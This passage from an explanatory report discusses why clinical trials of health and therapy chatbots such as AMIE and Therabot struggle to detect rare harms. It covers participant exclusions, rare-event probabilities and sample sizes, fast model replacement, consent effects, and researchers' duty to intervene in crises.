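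Researchers can also make a study safer by limiting who takes part. The AMIE team excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send a real patient to the emergency department. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer for the supervision, which ruled out people with only a phone. Hull and colleagues excluded Ash users with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts that required urgent help.

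Exclusions can fail when people disclose a problem gradually. Two patients began a conversation with AMIE about one complaint but really wanted to discuss a different concern from the one the clinic had recorded. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the team removed both patients from the study. Evaluators studying partial disclosure would have particular reason to keep such conversations.

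### Harms too rare for a trial

Even an unsupervised trial would probably miss a rare harm. The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives the chance that an event affecting a share r of users appears at least once among n of them:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If an event affects 1 in 1,000 users, a trial in which 200 people use the chatbot has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one case. If only half of the 200 participants get the chatbot and the rest go on a waiting list, the chance falls to 9.5%. The table applies this formula to the four studies.

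| Study | People who used the chatbot | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 100 | 9.5% |
| Therabot | 106 | 10% |
| Ash | 299 | 26% |
| Personal advice | 2,302 | 90% |

The 90% figure applies only to harms that could arise from a single 20-minute conversation. A delusion that develops over months would not appear, however many people took part.

If a serious event happens to 1 in 1,000 users, a study needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Showing that a chatbot causes such events takes far more users, since people also have crises without a chatbot. If a chatbot doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The same increase would mean 10,000 additional cases in a product with ten million users.

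Large trials also take time, and developers replace models quickly. The AMIE team took from April to November 2025 to complete 100 conversations, even after raising the payment from $25 to $50. At that pace, the same clinic would need nearly two decades to reach 3,000. Halfway through, the team had to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were too slow, so the results combine two systems. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published in November 2025, after OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.

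### Consent and the duty to intervene

People must know they are in a study to consent to it, and knowing this may affect what they say. AMIE's patients gave written consent and knew that a doctor was watching, although they could not see the doctor during the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think being watched may have improved the results, because it may make patients less likely to challenge the chatbot with claims they found online. People may also keep painful secrets from a chatbot when someone else is reading along. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the advice with caution, which could have made them less likely to follow it.

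Withholding help is a separate problem. The people on the Therabot trial's waiting list had clinical symptoms and waited eight weeks for access. Such a wait is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the chatbot works and participants can still seek other treatment. A trial that asked suicidal people to rely on an unsupervised chatbot would be much harder to defend.

Researchers who can see a disclosure of danger during a study also have a duty to act on it. Hepburn reports that when software detected a possible crisis, the Therabot app displayed a flashing button that connected the user to emergency services or a crisis line, and a team member called or texted the user. The chatbot conversation continued even if the user refused the call. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, told Hepburn that ending the conversation could itself lead to a serious outcome.

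When a participant mentions suicidal thoughts, a call from a clinician may save their life, but it also changes the result of the trial. If the participant then recovers, the improvement counts towards the Therabot group's average, and the researchers cannot know what would have happened with the chatbot alone. Withholding the call to find out would be unethical, so a supervised trial cannot measure how an unsupervised chatbot affects people in the greatest danger.
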